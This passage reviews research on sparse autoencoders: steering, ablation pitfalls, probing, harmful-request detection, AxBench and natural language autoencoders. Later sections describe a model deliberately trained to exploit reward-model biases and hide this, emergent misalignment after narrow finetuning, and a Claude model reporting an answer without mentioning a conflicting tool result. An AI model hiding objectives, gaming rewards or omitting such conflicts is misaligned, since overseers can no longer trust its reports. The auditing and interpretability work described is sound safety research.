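Steering with a fixed direction is most useful if the direction does roughly the same thing everywhere. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B by removing the same latent in many contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the logits. Removing a latent always moves the activation vector along the same line, but later layers can turn that movement into different changes in the output in different contexts.

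Consistent effects were very rare. The table covers latents that were selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in and that were active in enough contexts to analyse.

| Autoencoder | Latents analysed | One consistent direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 |
| Matryoshka with BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 |

The selection method probably contributed to these low numbers. It picked 12,900 latents from the ReLU autoencoder for this one kind of fact, and many of them may have had weak effects that were mostly noise.

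Hoang and colleagues also studied 239 latents that were active throughout tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule given in the prompt. Only three had a consistent effect. That shouldn't count against the others, because a latent that helps with copying has to promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another. Such a latent can be important to the computation even if it is useless as a fixed steering direction. These latents did matter as groups. On one task, removing nine TopK latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

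### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Tests with invented features often count a feature as recovered if some latent's direction is close enough to it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) checked whether such latents respond to their features. A toy network stored 22 features in 8 dimensions, and Bal trained TopK autoencoders on its activations. Bal paired each feature with the latent that had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it and counted a similarity of 0.90 or more as recovery. Bal then presented each feature alone.

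In a well-trained autoencoder, all 22 features counted as recovered, but the latents for two of them never fired, despite similarities above 0.999. In a deliberately poor one, 18 features counted as recovered, and three of their latents never fired. The abstract's much higher figure of 77% comes from an earlier run of the poor autoencoder and includes all 22 pairs, most of which had similarities below 0.90.

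This happened because the toy network stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Suppose feature A is at +1 on an axis, feature B is at −1, and a latent points towards +1. A gives the latent a pre-activation of 1, but B gives it −1, which ReLU sets to zero. The latent counts as a perfect match for both features only because Bal ignored the sign of the similarity. A signed comparison would have rejected it for B and might have found another latent pointing towards B, which Bal could have missed by keeping only the closest match for each feature.

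The result is therefore more a reason to be careful with unsigned matching than evidence that accurate directions are often inert. It also shows that a latent can steer a feature it doesn't detect. Forcing the latent to a negative value strongly increased B and hardly affected the other features, although the latent never responds to B. Bal repeated the audit on a public GPT-2 Small autoencoder with 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts passed and one of their latents never fired, but seven is too few to estimate a rate.

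### How much an effect proves

Almost any direction will change a network's output if the push along it is large enough. Under the gradient approximation, a small push has no effect only if it is at right angles to the gradient. In Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, a push in a random direction typically has about 1/48 of the effect of an equally large push in the best direction. So an effect on the output isn't by itself evidence that a latent is a unit of the network. Even dictionaries whose directions were kept close to random starting points worked about as well as ordinary ones for editing facts.

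Comparing a latent's direction with random directions is a useful test, but it can be too easy to pass. Engels and colleagues report that Wes Gurnee found that inserting a reconstruction harmed a model's predictions more than a random change of the same size. In follow-up studies, Stefan Heimersheim and others compared reconstructions with changes along the difference between two real activation vectors, and the reconstructions no longer did more harm. Networks are apparently more sensitive to the kinds of variation that occur in their own activations. Training fits a latent's direction to that variation, so changing activations along it could have a larger effect than a random change even if the latent doesn't stand for a single concept.

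A direction that mixes features can also pass a steering test. If it lies halfway between two perpendicular features, it has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, and steering along it strengthens both. Someone who expects the first feature will see it appear and may not check for the second.

Ablation can mislead for a different reason, which Delisle and Tan traced to the large first component. A TopK autoencoder can rebuild that component from several latents that point partly along it, if their other parts cancel. For example, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 10, add up to (12, 0). Removing the first leaves (6, −8), which has a large second coordinate that was absent from the original vector. The model's predictions may then get much worse, even though neither latent represents anything the model uses.

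In four models, removing only the part of a latent outside the first component caused 88–100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent, as this explanation predicts. The latents that look most important by this test can therefore be the least reliable. In the five most affected models, which include GPT-2, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random. Training on activations without the first component largely solved this problem, and 73–99.5% of the top 50 in affected models then reappeared in a second run.

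## How sparse autoencoders perform on practical tasks

Nobody can compare a real model's latents with its true features, so some researchers turned to tasks with measurable results. If an autoencoder finds the units a network works with, those units should help with some task that is hard to do without them.

Sparse autoencoders looked promising for classifying text from little data. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. When the activations have thousands of dimensions and there are only a few dozen labelled examples, many directions separate the examples perfectly, most of them by chance. A probe restricted to a few latents that represent real concepts is less likely to rely on a chance separation, so it should work better when data is scarce or flawed.

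### Probing with scarce or flawed data

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether one sentence entails another. They used the activation vector from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. They built the autoencoder's probe by fitting a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared it with logistic regression on the raw activations, regression on their principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

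They tested whether latent probes help someone who already has the other five methods. For each dataset, they selected the probe that did best on validation data, once with latent probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the test scores. The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, a latent probe was selected on 14 datasets, but including latent probes slightly lowered the average test score.

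The team then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or flipping up to half the labels. On average, latents gave no meaningful advantage in any of these conditions.

On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, latent probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The latent might still match something the network represents, the English phrase, but someone who read its label as the concept of a living room would wrongly expect it to respond to the French phrase too.

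An Anthropic team had earlier reported a small advantage for latents on one dataset, using each latent's maximum activation over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, latents outperformed the baseline probes on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. But those baselines still used only the last token. After Kantamneni's team added a baseline probe that learns which tokens to weight, the share fell to 8.7%.

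### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a task that matters more for safety, detecting harmful requests from users. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with some jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) and tested them on others. The test also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous prompt. They expected probes built from a few latents to generalise better than ordinary probes.

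An ordinary linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts than the autoencoder's latents, with an AUC above 0.999. A single latent wasn't enough to fit the training data. A set of about 20 fit it and also worked on new prompts of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoder had also lost some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the original autoencoder's reconstructions scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the activations themselves. On familiar prompts, the difference was less than 0.002, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the loss.

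Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for the poor performance. The dictionary might lack the relevant concepts or represent them badly, or its latents might represent accidental patterns as well as they represent the real signal. Alternatively, harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do poorly.

Suppose a perfect dictionary has one latent for each of 100 equally common kinds of harmful request, and each request activates exactly one of them. A probe limited to 20 latents can detect at most 20% of harmful requests, while a linear probe on the raw activations might detect them all if the 100 directions share a common component. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has failed to recover the network's features, though it is a good reason not to use that probe. Kantamneni and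 colleagues likewise accept that even the true units might help only mildly with probing.

The DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these results and similar ones from other groups. They thought the method would remain useful for some purposes but was unlikely to transform interpretability. By December 2025, the team was moving more broadly away from complete reverse-engineering and towards work that researchers can check on today's models (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* leaves open the possibility that a future form of autoencoder will be more useful than current ones.

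Farrell and colleagues found that suppressing latents was less effective than simpler methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons from a model. SAEBench still adopted their set-up as one of its tests. However, SAEBench mostly ranks autoencoders against one another, and the best of them may perform worse than a plain probe. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of autoencoder released over about 14 months and found that newer types gave slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

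### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Probing uses latents only to read a model's activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both concept detection and steering on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts, 500 per layer, came from Neuronpedia's automatically written labels for latents. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and supervised methods trained on 144 examples per concept.

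In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method steered it toward the concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for example, give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

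The table shows averages over the four layers. Difference in means is the average activation vector for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. LoRA finetunes a model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction for both tasks.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
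| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen from the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the latents' poor performance at detection came from their automatic labels. Choosing the latent using labelled examples, rather than by its automatic label, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues accept that poor automatic labels are part of the problem. However, 0.917 is only slightly above the 0.914 achieved by counting words on the same test.

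Better labels wouldn't have fixed the steering, since the latents that detected concepts better steered slightly worse. Linear probes were nearly the best at detection but steered worse than either kind of latent. A direction can be good for detecting a concept and bad for steering the model toward it, so failing at one task doesn't show that the direction is unrelated to the concept.

### Choosing latents by their effects

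One reply to AxBench is that it steered with the wrong latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that respond to features of the input from latents that affect the output. One latent in Gemma 2 responds strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it slightly has little effect, and amplifying it further makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying another latent, for hair, by the right amount produces fluent sentences that mention hair, even though that latent had an input score of zero.

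Their test for output latents needs no labelled data:

1. Multiply the latent's direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens it promotes most directly.
2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and amplify the latent strongly.
3. Check how probable the best-placed of the 20 tokens becomes. A high probability gives the latent a high output score.

Using only high-scoring latents, Arad and colleagues achieved steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 on AxBench in the two layers of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. In that study, LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580, and prompting scored about 1.07. The filter accounts for only part of what Arad and colleagues describe as a two- to threefold improvement, because their set-up scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it. Filtering therefore multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered averages also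 exclude every concept whose latent failed the test, while the other methods' averages cover all 500 concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags that users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each tag to the latent whose activity best predicted it and kept the 50 best pairs that passed their other checks. On several sites, steering with these latents worked about as well as AxBench's LoRA, but not as well as prompting. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so a carefully matched label was often a good guide to a latent's effect.

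This is decent evidence that some latents have the effects their labels suggest, but weaker evidence that a user could steer towards any concept, because the method picks concepts for which the dictionary happens to have a good latent. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents a form of controlled damage to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

Using a single latent may also be too restrictive when a concept is split across several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to steer. Latents with directions similar to a trained probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests adding related latents that a ranking by score would leave out.

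### Discovering concepts nobody specified

In a different reply, *Position* accepts most of the negative results but points out that probing, steering and unlearning all start from a concept the researcher already has in mind. Many methods work well once someone can name the concept and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary offers a list of candidate concepts when nobody knows which one to look for.

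*Position* attributes the poor probing results to reconstructions containing less information than the original activations. That makes sense with plenty of data, but with only a few examples, having the information in a more convenient form could matter more than losing some of it. The failure on scarce data therefore still needs another explanation.

Both probing studies contain small discoveries of the kind *Position* describes. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that in a dataset of human and AI writing, AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They could also have found this without an autoencoder, by running an ordinary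 probe over a large body of text and looking at the tokens that activated it most. But an ordinary probe gives only one direction to inspect, while a dictionary separates several possible causes.

Social scientists can use latents in the same way. Movva and colleagues looked for latents that predict how much attention a headline gets, and found one for expressions of surprise or shock. This is a finding about headlines, so it holds up if the pattern appears in new headlines, whether or not the language model itself uses that latent. A success like this therefore isn't evidence that the autoencoder has recovered a unit of the network.

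OpenAI's 2025 work on emergent misalignment used a sparse autoencoder to study why finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers looked for latents that had become more active after the finetuning and found several related to personas, including one for toxic characters. Amplifying that latent made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it in the finetuned model reduced the misbehaviour. The comparison let the researchers find a possible cause without specifying it beforehand, and the interventions tested it. These tests don't show that the latent represents a single trait, because a direction that mixes several related traits could have the same effects.

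Auditing a model with a hidden objective is a harder test of discovery. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic first trained the model on data describing a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent had to work out why the model behaved this way.

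In earlier work, such agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the fictional study, but failed with one trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoder only on general text, and it didn't reliably help. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. An autoencoder's usefulness for discovery is therefore limited by its training data, which is a serious problem for an auditor who doesn't know what data would be relevant.

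### A detector that people can inspect

In some applications, people need to check why a classifier made a decision. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a classifier of this kind to identify AI-generated text. They automatically generated a description of each latent and kept only the latents whose descriptions predicted their activity with a correlation of at least 0.7. They then combined these latents in a sparse logistic regression, so that, for example, a student accused of using AI could see which latents counted against their essay.

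The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, on text similar to the training data and on a less familiar test set.

| Detector | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B finetuned as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Counts of grammatical and stylistic features | 77.9 | 72.0 |
| Latents from the finetuned detector | 96.8 | 75.4 |
| Latents from the original Gemma 2 2B | 91.0 | 92.2 |

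The last row shows a practical success, since detectors constantly have to classify text from new models. But this may be due to the original model's activations rather than the latents. Latents from the finetuned detector generalised as badly as the detector itself, which suggests that the finetuning caused the poor generalisation. The main comparison doesn't include a linear probe on the original model's raw activations, the baseline that did so well in the earlier probing studies.

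Even beating that baseline wouldn't prove that the latents are the network's own units. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, dictionaries with random, frozen directions did almost as well on classification as ordinary ones, so a latent can be useful for a task merely because it correlates with the answer.

### Descriptions in sentences

The agents auditing the misaligned Claude did better with another tool from the same study, the natural language autoencoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation vector and then approximately reconstructs it, but the compressed form is text. One language model receives the vector in place of a word and writes a description of it. A second model turns the description back into a vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the first model for descriptions that let the second reconstruct the original accurately.

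This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first finetuned both models on summaries Claude wrote, so that the text would start out readable. This gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so the models were mostly relying on the meaning of the text rather than a private code.

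The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian long before the model produced any, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

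In the audit, agents with natural language autoencoders could identify the hidden objective without access to training data. The comparison with sparse autoencoders isn't quite even, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the describing model as a copy of the misaligned one. Its weights already held knowledge of the fictional study, and its descriptions may have included some of that knowledge in addition to what the activation vector contained. Such descriptions would still help an auditor, but they are less certain evidence of what the vector represents.

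The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims are more reliable when they recur over several tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

A sparse autoencoder is much less likely than a natural language autoencoder to produce made-up information, because its encoder is a single linear step followed by a threshold. Researchers can see exactly which pattern in the vector activated a latent, and the encoder takes little enough compute to run on every token. However, its set of latents is fixed, and each one still needs an interpretation. A natural language autoencoder can describe a combination that no latent covers, but researchers can't trace a sentence back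 to a part of the vector. It also writes about 500 tokens per vector, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Researchers can use the two methods together. In one test, they rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The written descriptions suggested that the model had worked out its answer before calling the tool. The team then traced the influence of individual latents. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and it influenced the answer more than a latent for the tool's result.
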